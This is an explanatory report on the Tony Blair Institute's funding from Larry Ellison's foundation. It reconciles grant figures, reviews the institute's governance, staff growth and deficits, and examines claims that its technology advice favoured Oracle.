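# The Tony Blair Institute's funding from Larry Ellison and its growth in staff

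## The institute, its donor and who controls it

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit company in London that advises governments and publishes policy papers. Tony Blair, the British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, set it up in December 2016 and still leads it as executive chairman. By the end of 2024 it had a presence in more than 40 countries, with teams inside many of the governments it advises, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025).

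Larry Ellison, the American billionaire who founded the software company Oracle, is one of TBI's largest donors. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that his private foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. TBI's average number of staff more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. The money is contentious because Oracle sells software to governments and TBI advises governments on software, among other things. Some former employees told the three journalists that their work had come to feel like selling technology. TBI says it promotes no technology provider, including Oracle. Judging between these accounts requires some knowledge of who controls TBI and how much outsiders can learn about its income.

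### From several organisations to one

After leaving office, Blair set up several separate organisations. The Africa Governance Initiative advised African leaders and their offices, and the Tony Blair Faith Foundation did interfaith work. A commercial business, Tony Blair Associates, earned fees through two sets of companies called Windrush and Firerush. When he announced the new organisation, Blair said the commercial arm had 30 projects in more than 12 countries outside Africa.

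In September 2016 Blair emailed his staff, who then numbered around 200, to say that he would close the business and bring everyone into one organisation. In the email, reproduced in the Tony Blair Institute's *Tony Blair staff announcement* (2016), he said that the commercial reserves would go to the not-for-profit work, that he would give that work 80 per cent of his time without pay, and that he would keep "a small number of personal consultancies" for his income.

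Sources disagree on how much Blair gave. On 1 December 2016, the day it registered as a company, the Tony Blair Institute (2016) put the reserves of Windrush Ventures Limited, whose ownership Blair was transferring, at "around £8m". A month later Cowburn (2017), in *Tony Blair 'gifts' over £9m to his new policy unit*, gave the sum as £9.2 million, and "about £9 million" has been the usual figure since. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018) record a gift of $8.8 million, which was closer to £7 million at the exchange rates of the time. The last figure is the most reliable because it comes from filed accounts. Whichever figure is used, the gift was seed money for an organisation that turned over $34.8 million in its first year.

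Technology was a small part of TBI's work in that first year. The institute advised 14 African governments on matters such as rural electrification in Rwanda and a pharmaceutical strategy for Ethiopia. It also ran a schools programme on open-mindedness that reached more than 73,000 students, published research on religious extremism, and kept a team on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. One report, in a British policy series that also covered immigration and housing, was about a modern technology programme for government.

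Since then TBI's income has come mainly from government contracts and philanthropy. The two are not always easy to tell apart, because governments have also made donations. In 2018 TBI confirmed gifts from the US State Department and Saudi Arabia. Foundations other than Ellison's have paid for particular programmes, as the Gates Foundation did for vaccination advisers in Africa. TBI also receives a smaller amount from companies. Amin and Geoghegan reported in *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"* (September 2026) that companies including BP and Uber belong to a TBI membership scheme that offers networking at party conferences, with fees starting at $25,000 a year.

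### What Blair can do, and what TBI must publish

TBI is a private company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. Instead it has members, who each promise to contribute a fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails with debts. Blair is the only member, described in TBI's 2024 accounts as the "sole subscribing member" and in its earlier statements as the "sole owner". "Sole owner" describes his control fairly but is misleading about money, because he has no stake he could sell and TBI undertook in 2018 to put any surplus back into the organisation.

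Members ultimately control a British company. Under the Companies Act 2006, they can remove a director by a simple majority and amend the articles of association, the company's constitution, by a three-quarters majority. A sole member can do both alone. Directors manage the business and owe their legal duties to the company, not to whoever appointed them. TBI's directors could therefore outvote Blair at a board meeting, but he could then replace them.

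As the company's only member, Blair could also change the rule on his pay. TBI said when it registered that its articles, on Blair's own instruction, bar him from any salary, and the 2024 accounts confirm that he takes none. There is no sign that he wants to change the rule.

Ellison's foundation, by contrast, has no vote because it is not a member, and it could not become one without Blair's consent, however much it gave. If Ellison has influence over TBI, it must come through something other than formal control, whether that is the conditions attached to a grant, the fear of losing the next one, shared staff and meetings, or agreement between the two men about technology. These are much harder to document than a shareholding and require different evidence.

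In November 2024 the register at Companies House, the British registrar of companies, showed five directors.

| Director | Appointed | Role or occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair | 1 December 2016 | Executive chairman |
| Catherine Rimmer | 13 February 2017 | Chief executive, formerly Blair's chief of staff |
| David-John Collins | 1 August 2017 | Communications |
| Awo Ablo | 1 August 2019 | TBI executive until March 2025, non-executive since |
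| Christopher Yiu | 27 July 2022 | Policy |

Three other directors had resigned, all by the end of July 2019. So the only change to the board between the start of the large grants in 2021 and November 2024 was Yiu's arrival.

TBI is not a registered charity. A charity in England has trustees, who normally serve unpaid and must act for the public benefit. The Charity Commission regulates charities, can investigate them and limits their political campaigning. TBI has no such regulator. "Not-for-profit" describes what TBI does with its surpluses and is not a legal status in itself.

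It does have the ordinary duties of a large company. Its filings at Companies House consist of yearly group accounts, a yearly statement confirming its registered details, notices of directors joining and leaving, and an entry for Blair as a "person with significant control", the legal term for whoever ultimately controls a company. The accounts must state turnover, average staff numbers, staff costs and the best-paid director's pay, and an auditor must check them.

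No rule requires TBI to name its donors or state what each gave, even if one man provides most of its income. Charity status would not have changed this, because charities can usually leave their donors unnamed too. The public knows the size of Ellison's gifts chiefly because American law requires private foundations to publish tax returns that list their grants.

### Ellison, Oracle and the foundation

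Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 and was its chief executive until 2014. He has since been executive chair and chief technology officer, and is the company's largest stockholder, according to its proxy statement (Oracle, 2025).

Oracle is a listed company based in Austin, Texas. It makes database software and rents out computing capacity over the internet, and public bodies are important customers. In Britain it had earned £1.1 billion from the public sector since the start of 2022, according to figures from the procurement analysts Tussell that Geoghegan and colleagues published in 2025.

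The Larry Ellison Foundation is a private grant-making body and legally separate from Oracle. The £257 million came from the foundation, not Oracle, so it is wrong to call it "Oracle funding", as people often do. Ellison still has a financial interest in Oracle's business, because his own fortune rises and falls with the company's share price, and a government that moves its records onto Oracle's systems adds to that fortune.

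Blair and Ellison had dealings long before the large grants. In 2003, while Blair was prime minister, they posed for photographs at Downing Street to mark a gift of supplies to 40 specialist schools, which were state secondary schools given extra funding to focus on a particular subject. Geoghegan and colleagues date the relationship from this kind of charitable giving, which they note cynics in the technology industry call "land and expand".

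TBI's next tie was with Oracle itself. In November 2020, shortly before the first Covid-19 vaccines won approval in the West, the two launched a cloud-based system, built on Oracle's software, for African governments to manage their vaccination programmes. Ghana, Rwanda and Sierra Leone were the first to adopt it. TBI already had standing with governments there: the Africa Governance Initiative had worked with Sierra Leone's during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, and Rwanda was among its oldest clients. The vaccination project came before the large grants from Ellison's foundation, so the grants did not start the partnership, though they may have enlarged it or changed its character.

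Awo Ablo is the most visible formal link between TBI and Oracle. She joined the Africa Governance Initiative in May 2016 as director of development and external relations ("development" in a non-profit job title generally means fundraising). She moved to TBI in March 2017, ran its external relations and became a company director in August 2019. Oracle (2022) announced her election to its own board, effective 22 March 2022, about a year after the large grants began. In the announcement, Ellison said Ablo had years of experience with heads of state and government and could advise on how to "better meet the needs of our government customers around the world".

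For the next three years Ablo was an executive and a director of TBI and a director of Oracle, while the foundation of Larry Ellison, Oracle's largest stockholder, was financing TBI on a scale that no other British think tank could match. Oracle classes her as an independent director, which under New York Stock Exchange rules means that its board has judged her to have no material relationship with the company. That judgement does not address how far TBI depended on Ellison. Accounting standards do not treat two organisations as related merely because they share a director, so Ablo's two seats would not by themselves oblige TBI to report its dealings with Oracle as related-party transactions.

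Ablo cannot steer either organisation by herself. She is one of five directors at TBI, where Blair can overrule them all, and was one of 13 nominees for Oracle's board in 2025. But her seats on both boards create a channel between them, because she hears the plans of each and can see where they overlap. Ellison said he wanted her for her knowledge of governments, which she had gained largely at TBI.

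Ablo left TBI's staff in March 2025 to become president of Co-Impact, a philanthropic fund, but kept both directorships. Oracle's stockholders re-elected her in November 2025 with about 84 per cent of the votes cast. Her term runs until the next annual meeting, which the company set for 18 November 2026. *Awo Ablo*, Co-Impact's profile of her, lists both directorships as current and mentions that she is due to become the fund's chief executive in January 2027. It also lists a past seat on the board of the Ellison Institute Research Foundation in California, so she has had ties to Ellison outside Oracle as well.

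Three kinds of record provide evidence of how the money affected TBI. The foundation's tax returns (Form 990-PF) can show how much it paid or promised TBI and in which year, but not how TBI spent it. TBI's company accounts can show its total income, staff numbers and deficits, though they don't separate Ellison's money from other income. Staff testimony, together with documents that British authorities released under freedom of information law, can show how the work changed from day to day, but most of the 29 current and former employees who spoke to Geoghegan and colleagues did so anonymously.

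## What Ellison's foundation has paid and pledged

The Larry Ellison Foundation paid TBI about $200 million from 2021 to 2024. At the end of 2024, it had yet to pay about $148 million of a pledge. The two sums add up to the reported £257 million.

The evidence is the foundation's Form 990-PF, which lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved but not yet paid. Most conflicting figures come from mixing up the two lists, the years or the currencies.

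| Year to December | Grant paid to TBI | Pledge to TBI still unpaid at year end | Foundation's total charitable spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $33.8m | about $50m | $41.4m |
| 2022 | $44.0m | $271.9m | $45.2m |
| 2023 | $52.5m | $218m | $54.7m |
| 2024 | $70.0m | about $148m (calculated) | $76.4m |

The spending totals come from *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, a page in the tax-return database run by ProPublica, an American newsroom. Kindora, a fundraising-data site, lists the exact amounts of the last three grants as $44,000,000, $52,455,000 and $69,962,501.

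The 2021 payment is less certain. The usual figure is $33.8 million, but Times Higher Education's *US tech billionaire unveils University of Oxford scholars scheme*, from October 2023, gives $33 million. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, one version of the report from the 2025 journalistic investigation into TBI, puts the payments for 2021 to 2023 at $130 million. Subtracting the 2022 and 2023 grants leaves about $33.5 million, which matches the usual figure within rounding.

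TBI has become almost the only beneficiary of the foundation. It received 97 per cent of the foundation's charitable spending in 2022, and in 2024 the foundation made a single grant of nearly $70 million, according to Impala's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*. The foundation's other projects include a wildlife conservation centre in Saratoga, California.

### Fixing the years

Kindora dates the last three grants to 2023, 2024 and 2025, each a year too late. Beside its "2025" grant it lists total assets of $116.9 million and spending of $76.4 million, which are the foundation's 2024 figures in ProPublica's database. GrantExec's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* also dates the $44.0 million grant a year late. Both sites probably used the year a return was filed instead of the year it covers. Cause IQ's *The Lawrence Ellison Foundation* shows that the tax authority received each of the returns for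 2021, 2022 and 2023 in November of the following year.

Other sites get the amounts wrong. Granted AI lists the 2023 grant under the right year but shows $90.2 million in grants for 2022, twice what the foundation paid. Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* counts $640.7 million in grants since 2018, although the foundation spent only $177.5 million on charity in the five years to 2022. Intellispect adds pledges to payments, and it may count a multi-year pledge again each time it reappears.

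### When the foundation made the large pledge

The foundation reported the large pledge in its 2022 return. Intellispect's list for that year has two entries for TBI, $44 million and $271.92 million, with nothing to show how they differ. The larger cannot be a payment, because the foundation spent only $45.2 million that year. The list also includes $919,000 for the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund and $500,000 for a charity called Reach to Teach, and both amounts are recorded as payments in 2023. Intellispect has therefore evidently combined grants paid in 2022 with grants approved for later payment.

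The tax authority received that return on 13 November 2023. A month earlier, Times Higher Education reported that Ellison was expected to give another "$50 billion", evidently a mistake for $50 million. The article probably drew on the 2021 return. This suggests that the first pledge was about $50 million and that the foundation made the much larger one during 2022.

The $218 million is almost certainly the unpaid part of the 2022 pledge. Subtracting the 2023 grant from the $271.92 million pledge leaves $219.5 million, and the difference of about $1.5 million is unexplained. Agência Pública describes the $218 million as pledged "since then", meaning after the payments of 2021 to 2023, which is probably wrong.

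### From $348 million to £257 million

The $130 million paid by the end of 2023 and the $218 million then outstanding add up to $348 million. That is £257 million at about $1.35 to the pound, the rate in September 2025, when Geoghegan and colleagues published their investigation. Converting each year's payments at that year's average rate, and the pledge at the rate at the end of 2023, gives more than £270 million. The dollar total is better to use because the figure in pounds depends on the date of conversion.

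The $70 million grant of 2024 did not change the $348 million total, which already included the whole pledge. The grant raised the amount the foundation had paid from $130.3 million to $200.2 million and reduced the amount still to be paid from $218 million to $148 million. Adding it to the total, to get $418 million, counts it twice. Calculating from the original $271.92 million instead gives a slightly higher total of $349.7 million, with $149.5 million unpaid.

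ProPublica's latest return is for 2024, so any payments since January 2025 would have reduced the balance further.

TBI may not receive the rest. At the end of 2024 the foundation had net assets of $107.2 million, less than the unpaid part of the pledge. It received $178.9 million in contributions in 2023 and none in 2024. To pay in full, it will need large investment gains or more contributions, presumably from Ellison. He is the foundation's sole director, so he decides whether it pays.

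The foundation does not record the pledge as a debt either, since its liabilities at the end of 2024 were only $9.6 million. Under American accounting rules, a conditional promise stays off the balance sheet until the recipient meets the conditions. But a foundation that records only cash received and paid would also leave the pledge off, so the omission does not show whether Ellison attached conditions.

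### Two rival totals

InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a profile on an American site about advocacy groups and their funders, puts Ellison's support at $338 million or more, $10 million below the $348 million figure. Someone probably converted £257 million back into dollars. At $1.315 to the pound, roughly the rate at the end of October 2025, it comes to $338 million, and InfluenceWatch was consulting its sources that same week. The foundation's $10 million grant to Blair's American charity in 2020 cannot explain the gap, because the $348 million figure starts in 2021.

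The Guardian has reported that Ellison's foundation gave £52 million for 2023 and promised £163 million. The 2023 grant was $52.5 million, or about £42 million at that year's average rate, so the newspaper seems to have printed the dollar figure as pounds. The £163 million was correctly converted from $218 million, at $1.34 to the pound. Adding the two figures therefore mixes currencies.

### Earlier money through Blair's American charity

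Ellison's foundation supported Blair's work before the direct grants began. It gave to the Tony Blair Foundation, a New York charity with one employee that raises money for TBI, according to Cause IQ's *Tony Blair Foundation*. Granted AI lists a $10 million grant in 2020. Impala puts the total given to the charity by Ellison's foundation at $25 million but gives no dates. Sites like these often count grants twice, so the $10 million figure is safer.

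Ellison's foundation probably promised the $10 million in 2019 or earlier and paid it in 2020. American charities usually record a firm promise as income in the year the donor makes it, and ProPublica's *The Tony Blair Foundation* shows that the charity reported contributions of $32.9 million in 2019 but only $1.9 million in 2020. If Impala's total is right, most of the other $15 million must also date from before 2021, because the charity took in only $5.2 million from all donors in 2021 and does not appear among the Ellison foundation's grants for the next three years.

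The headline total of $348 million excludes all of this. Including it would raise the total to $358 million, or to $373 million using Impala's figure.

The charity's spending fell from $19.0 million in 2020 to $0.3 million in 2021, just as the foundation began to pay TBI directly. So the funding changed route in 2021 as well as increasing, and a count that starts from zero that year exaggerates the increase because it leaves out the earlier gifts. Ellison was probably already a donor when TBI and Oracle launched their vaccination system in November 2020.

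### "Effective governance work in Africa"

The 2020 grant, the direct grants of 2022 to 2024 and the large pledge all have the same stated purpose: "to support effective governance work in Africa". TBI's public defence is compatible with that purpose. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) quotes Benedict Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, as telling the media that there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced".

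If TBI ring-fenced Ellison's money for African governance, meaning it kept the money for that use alone, it did not use his grants to pay for its British papers on AI and health data. Ellison reportedly decided not to fund the AI Incubator, TBI's unit for building government software, which is some evidence that he chooses which of its activities to fund.

But a ring-fence separates donor and recipient less than it seems to. If TBI would have spent $30 million of its other income in Africa anyway, a grant spent entirely in Africa could cover that work and free the $30 million for use in London. Ellison's grants were large enough for this to matter, since the one for 2023 equalled more than a third of that year's turnover.

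TBI was already working with Oracle in Africa, and "effective governance" could include advising a health ministry to move its records to a cloud service. Restricting Ellison's money to African work would therefore not answer the former employees who say they had to promote Oracle's products to African governments, because the money would go to the part of TBI's work they complain about.

The tax returns cannot settle this, because they omit the grant agreement, any conditions in it, and any breakdown of spending by country or project. Further paperwork should exist. When an American private foundation gives to a foreign body that is not a recognised charity, it must by law either establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity, or sign an agreement limiting the money to charitable purposes and collect regular reports on how the recipient spends it. In the second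 case the tax authority receives only a summary.

It is also unclear who at the foundation would read such reports. In 2020 the foundation had a paid executive director, Matthew Symonds, and several strategy and finance staff. Symonds left in February 2021, and Cause IQ lists no employees for 2023, when the foundation paid TBI $52.5 million.

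## Staff, income and deficits in the institute's accounts

TBI's turnover doubled from about $81 million in 2021 to $161.3 million in 2024, and its average headcount rose from 337 to 786. Costs grew faster than income, so the institute went from surpluses of about $17 million a year to deficits. Ellison's grants equalled about two-fifths of turnover over the four years, but they do not explain all of the growth.

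The table draws on the summaries that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) publishes with its accounts: *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2018* (2019), *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023), *Financial Statements Year Ending 31 December 2023* and the statements for 2024. Figures labelled "calculated" are derived from the changes TBI reported.

| Year | Average headcount | Turnover | Total surplus or deficit | Reserves at year end |
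|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | $45.2m | +$3.5m | $9.3m (calculated) |
| 2021 | 337 | $81.2m (calculated) | +$17.0m | $22.8m (calculated) |
| 2022 | 514 | $121.2m (calculated) | +$16.8m | $39.6m |
| 2023 | – | $145.3m | −$2.2m | $37.4m |
| 2024 | 786 | $161.3m | −$4.3m | $33.1m |

TBI probably lost money over 2019 and 2020 combined. After its first year, it employed 221 people and had reserves of $5.8 million, according to its *Financial statements year ending 31 December 2017*. The 2018 surplus raised the reserves to about $9.3 million, but subtracting the surpluses of 2021 and 2022 from the reserves at the end of 2022 leaves only $5.8 million for the end of 2020. So TBI's reserves did not grow overall in the three years before the direct grants from Ellison's foundation began.

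A British private company must file its accounts within nine months of its year end, so TBI's 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026. Five days before that deadline, Amin and Geoghegan still cited the 2024 accounts as the latest.

### Why some reports give more than 900 staff

In September 2025 Geoghegan and colleagues wrote that TBI had grown to more than 900 staff, and Wikipedia's article on TBI listed 1,000 or more the following month. Both figures are consistent with the 786 in the accounts, which is an average for 2024. Companies calculate this average by adding up the number of employees in each month and dividing by twelve, so a growing organisation usually ends the year with more employees than its average. For example, one that grew steadily from 672 to 900 employees would report 786.

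The higher figures also date from 2025, at least eight months after the accounts end, and may include contractors, whom the legal average leaves out. A staff of more than 900 is plausible for mid-2025. The accounts are the better source for comparing years because their method stays the same.

Amin and Geoghegan's figure of "over 700 staff" for September 2026 probably reflects the same 786 rather than a sharp fall, because they give it in the same sentence as the 2024 turnover.

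### Pay, and how TBI compares with other think tanks

Geoghegan and colleagues found that TBI's best-paid director earned $400,000 in 2018 and $1.26 million in 2023. Turnover also roughly tripled between those years. Blair himself takes no salary. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that top earners in the AI Incubator, who are below the board, make up to £370,000.

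Two of Britain's best-known think tanks, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), each had an income of £4.3 million in 2023–24. TBI's turnover for 2023 was about £117 million at that year's average exchange rate, or 27 times as much. Ellison's grant for that year was about ten times the income of either think tank.

The comparison with Policy Exchange and IPPR overstates TBI's size as a think tank, because much of its money pays for advisers who work inside foreign governments. UnHerd (2023) reported that some insiders thought of it as a "McKinsey for world leaders", after the management consultancy. Neither Policy Exchange nor IPPR has an advisory business nearly that large. TBI's spending on British policy research alone would be the fairer figure to compare with theirs, but TBI doesn't publish it.

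### Ellison's share of turnover

Each year's grant as a percentage of that year's turnover is a rough measure of how far TBI relied on Ellison. In 2024 the figure was 43 per cent, based on a grant of $70.0 million and turnover of $161.3 million.

| Year | Ellison's grant as a share of turnover | Turnover from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 42% | $47.4m |
| 2022 | 36% | $77.2m |
| 2023 | 36% | $92.8m |
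| 2024 | 43% | $91.3m |

Ellison's share of TBI's income over the four years is 39 per cent. TBI has insisted that he is only one of many major funders, and its 2024 accounts describe "a diversified funding model" as central to its independence. TBI may well have many funders, but Ellison was almost certainly the largest in 2024, since any other source would have had to supply more than three-quarters of the remaining income to match him.

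The calculation assumes that TBI counted each grant as income in the year it arrived. The foundation and TBI both end their financial years in December, but TBI may have counted some of the money later, because an organisation that receives money for a particular purpose may have to record it as deferred income until it does the work. TBI clearly did not count the whole pledge as income when Ellison's foundation made it in 2022, because the pledge, about $272 million, was more than twice TBI's turnover that year.

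If TBI counted every grant a full year late, Ellison's share would be 28 per cent in 2022, 30 per cent in 2023 and 33 per cent in 2024. The true figures probably lie between these and those in the table, so a quarter of turnover is a safe minimum.

### Government demand or Ellison's money

TBI says it grew because governments wanted more of its help. Its 2022 accounts describe "global expansion driven by government demand", with work in nearly 30 countries. It started work in eight new countries in each of the next two years. Its critics credit Ellison. Geoghegan and colleagues wrote that his donations had helped it grow to more than 900 staff.

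Between 2021 and 2024, Ellison's yearly grant to the institute rose by about $36 million and the institute's turnover rose by about $80 million, so Ellison supplied about 45 per cent of the increase.

Ellison's share of the growth depends on the starting year, because turnover in 2021 already included a grant of $33.8 million. Measured from 2018, before the direct grants began, turnover rose by $116 million, and Ellison's $70 million made up 60 per cent of the increase. That share is somewhat too high if any of his earlier gifts to Blair's American charity reached TBI in 2018.

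Much of the difference comes from 2021 itself. The copy of Wikipedia's article gives TBI's spending in 2020 as £48.3 million, almost certainly a mislabelled dollar figure, since TBI reports in dollars. TBI had little in reserve, so its income that year was probably close to its spending, at around $50 million. Turnover would then have risen by about $30 million in 2021, slightly less than the first direct grant. But part of that grant seems to have replaced money that had previously come through the American charity, so other sources must have grown too.

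Ellison supplied about a quarter of the increase in TBI's turnover in 2022 and about a third in 2023. TBI's other income almost doubled over those two years, which is good evidence for the institute's own account. In 2024 Ellison's grant rose by $17.5 million and turnover by only $16.0 million, so income from everyone else fell slightly. His money accounts for all of that year's growth, unless TBI counted some of it in a later year.

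The same method gives a rough estimate of how many jobs the grants paid for. TBI's total costs in 2024, including offices and travel, were about $207,000 per employee. At that rate, the 2024 grant would cover about 340 of the 786 staff, and the increase in the grant since 2021 would cover about 175 of the 449 jobs TBI had added. These figures only illustrate the scale, and they assume that an adviser in Malawi costs as much as one in London, which is unlikely.

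TBI's income from sources other than Ellison includes money from donors and companies as well as fees from governments. Solomon Hughes, a columnist for the left-wing *Morning Star*, writes in *What does the Tony Blair Institute actually do?* that TBI made most of its $121 million in 2022 by advising foreign governments. That is possible only if governments supplied at least 78 per cent of the income that did not come from Ellison. The Gates Foundation was also paying for vaccination work in six African countries at the time, which leaves little margin for the claim to be true.

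Demand and donations are compatible explanations for TBI's growth. A government may be eager for advisers whom somebody else pays for, and TBI describes its work with Oracle as help for "some of the poorest countries in the world". Donations would then let TBI meet real demand with more staff than fees could have supported. Governments did ask for TBI's services, as it says, but its critics are right that it could not have grown as it did without Ellison. Only a breakdown of fees and donations could show how many governments wanted the advice enough to pay its full cost.

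Ellison's foundation gave its money for governance work in Africa. In 2018 TBI's funding for Africa from all sources was $17.2 million, almost double the 2017 figure. The foundation's 2024 grant was four times the 2018 total. If TBI spent the whole grant as the foundation intended, its African work must have grown greatly, mostly with Ellison's money.

### From surpluses to deficits

TBI saved some of its new income before spending it on staff. Its surpluses in 2021 and 2022 totalled $33.8 million, equal to 43 per cent of what Ellison's foundation paid in those years, and raised its reserves from about $5.8 million to $39.6 million.

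In 2023, TBI's costs rose by some $57 million to $152.8 million, while its turnover rose by $24.1 million. The 2022 costs, calculated from the increase TBI reported, were about $95 million. TBI said it was investing significantly in its workforce. It evidently hired faster than its income grew, either because it expected more contracts or because the large pledge made future funding look secure.

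Turnover per employee fell from about $241,000 in 2021 to $205,000 in 2024, while costs per employee rose from about $182,000 to $207,000 over the same period.

TBI's 2024 accounts show a deficit of $1.2 million before tax and a total deficit of $4.3 million. Operating costs of $163.0 million exceeded turnover by $1.7 million, but other items, probably interest on TBI's cash, reduced the deficit before tax to $1.2 million. Tax and currency adjustments then added $3.1 million. The total deficit matches the fall in reserves from $37.4 million to $33.1 million.

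In 2023 the adjustments went the other way, reducing a deficit before tax of $7.3 million to a total deficit of $2.2 million. TBI's total deficit therefore nearly doubled in 2024, while its deficit before tax fell by more than four-fifths. The figure before tax is the better guide to how TBI was running, because exchange rates can easily move the total for an organisation that has its headquarters in London and reports in dollars. On that measure, TBI's finances improved in 2024 and came close to its target of roughly breaking even.

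Staff costs rose by 24 per cent in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch, while total costs rose by only 7 per cent. If staff still made up more than half of all spending, as in 2022, TBI must have cut its other costs by at least $8 million.

These deficits were small, but so were the reserves, which would have covered about ten weeks of spending at the 2024 rate. If Ellison's grant had stopped and nothing else had changed, the reserves would have run out in under six months. Ellison has no vote at TBI, but its directors could hardly have ignored the risk of losing his funding.

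### Layoffs and the Brussels office

According to InfluenceWatch, the Financial Times reported on 25 October 2025 that TBI was restructuring and laying off staff amid continued losses, while expanding its AI work and looking for new donors. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva later reported that dozens of people had been laid off. That was probably at most a tenth of TBI's 800 or 900 staff, so it remained far larger than in 2021.

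One former employee told the three journalists that the "main reason" for the restructuring was TBI's shift from consultancy towards providing technology itself. Other sources said TBI had taken money from elsewhere in the organisation for the AI Incubator after Ellison decided not to fund it. TBI declined to comment. The accounts give the former employee's explanation some support, because a deficit before tax of less than 1 per cent of turnover would not by itself force dozens of redundancies. But the accounts end in December 2024, and TBI's finances may have worsened in 2025.

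The reorganisation was still going on in May 2026, according to a Politico story that appears in Viral Showbiz Pinay's *Tony Blair’s consultancy doubles down on AI and restructures in Europe* (2026). Responding to a report that it would cut staff as it moved towards AI, TBI told Politico that it was conducting "an ongoing organisational review to reshape and restructure". The changes affected its Brussels office, which had opened in 2023, but TBI planned to keep a presence in the city to support Andreea Zugravu, a former McKinsey partner whom it had appointed managing director for Europe earlier that year. It also planned to open a centre for "leading in the age of AI" in the autumn.

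### The corporate network

Companies can join TBI's membership scheme, the Global Network for Change, as associates for $25,000 a year, and higher tiers cost more. Internal documents that Amin and Geoghegan obtained list AstraZeneca, Microsoft, Amazon and Octopus Energy among the members. TBI offers members networking at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes".

An anonymous source told Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, that at least one company paid £500,000 to join. "We were charging whatever we could get away with charging," the source said. The entry fee is documented, but the £500,000 figure comes only from this source.

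TBI planned 21 events for the Labour Party's conference in September 2026, with 14 ministers due to speak. Uber's British policy director was to discuss self-driving cars on a panel with the roads minister. The president of ServiceNow, a software company with defence contracts, was to introduce a conversation with the defence secretary. Bright (2026) also reported in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference* that technology companies had sponsored and appeared on TBI panels there. TBI's programme showed which companies supported an event, but not that they belonged to the network.

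Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the arrangement "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former employee had similar concerns and recalled a colleague's warning not to make it sound as if members were paying for access. TBI denied doing "anything improper or contrary to rules". It said that it does not lobby for members, has a rigorous independence policy, and is no different from other organisations whose sponsors cover the cost of events. When Geoghegan asked further questions, including one about the £500,000, TBI accused him of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and refused to answer.

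TBI has a point about sponsorship, which is lawful and common at British party conferences. But a yearly membership that includes a role in policy programmes goes further than paying for a room. TBI has never published the list of members or the fees, so it is hard for anyone attending a panel, including ministers, to tell which speakers work for its paying members.

TBI would not say how much the network earns. Covering the 2024 pre-tax deficit would take 48 associate members, which is achievable. Replacing Ellison's grant for that year would take about 2,800, or roughly a hundred companies paying £500,000 each.

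## The turn to technology and AI, and Oracle's part in it

The Tony Blair Institute says it offered "tech-related support" to 20 per cent of its portfolio countries in 2020 and to 84 per cent in 2022. In 2024, it says, more than 90 per cent of its 122 active projects involved "technology-driven support".

These figures do not form a single trend, because the earlier ones count countries and the 2024 one counts projects. In the earlier figures, a country with ten projects counts in full even if TBI offered it technology advice on only one, and the word "offered" does not show whether the government accepted. The 2024 figure covers work under way, but its definition is very loose. TBI calls technology "the enabler" of all its advice on strategy, policy and delivery, so a rural health project with a patient database would probably qualify.

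Neither measure is a share of the budget, since a project can employ two advisers or twenty. The summaries TBI publishes with its accounts give no figure for spending on technology or AI and no separate count of AI projects. Much of the technology was fairly ordinary. In 2022 TBI worked on passport services in Kenya, digital vaccination passes in Senegal and free wifi in Malawi's schools, hospitals and markets.

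The rise from 20 to 84 per cent coincided with both the first direct grants from Ellison's foundation and the pandemic, when many governments urgently needed digital systems. TBI attributes the rise to government demand. Ellison's foundation was already giving through Blair's American charity in 2020, so Agência Pública's description of that year as "before the Ellison money" is not quite right.

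TBI's interest in AI also predates the direct grants. In 2020, when Ethiopia was on the brink of civil war, TBI staff were drafting an AI policy for the country. The draft proposed self-driving cars, partly because of the "ideal terrain variations". One of the drafters wrote in the margin: "So we're saying test in Ethiopia because of its challenging terrain…?"

### What staff told the journalists

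That draft became public in September 2025, when two investigative newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, published interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of whom spoke anonymously. Geoghegan and Bulman wrote the version in the New Statesman, a British political magazine, and Agência Pública, a Brazilian newsroom, published a longer one.

The journalists found that TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats by 2023. Teams met at TBI's London headquarters, sometimes with Oracle executives, Macon-Cooney, and Ablo, who sat on both boards. Oracle also hosted senior TBI employees at its headquarters in Austin, and one TBI employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership. Former staff recalled earlier "hush-hush" retreats at Ellison's properties in the United States. One said the meetings felt as if the two were "part of the same organisation".

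TBI replied that it and Oracle are "two separate entities" and that it is proud of their collaboration. It has not disputed in its published replies that the retreats took place.

A more serious charge is that Oracle used TBI's teams to find customers. One former employee said Oracle staff began putting meetings in TBI colleagues' calendars to learn what TBI was doing in each country and "scope out opportunities". Regular joint calls followed. In Kenya, former staff said, TBI's work narrowed from a broad range of projects to pushing Oracle's technology, and officials heard the pitch so often that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Another former employee said the job felt "a lot like tech sales and tech PR".

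TBI denies this. It told the journalists that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests" or for any other technology provider, and that it is impartial when it helps governments with technology.

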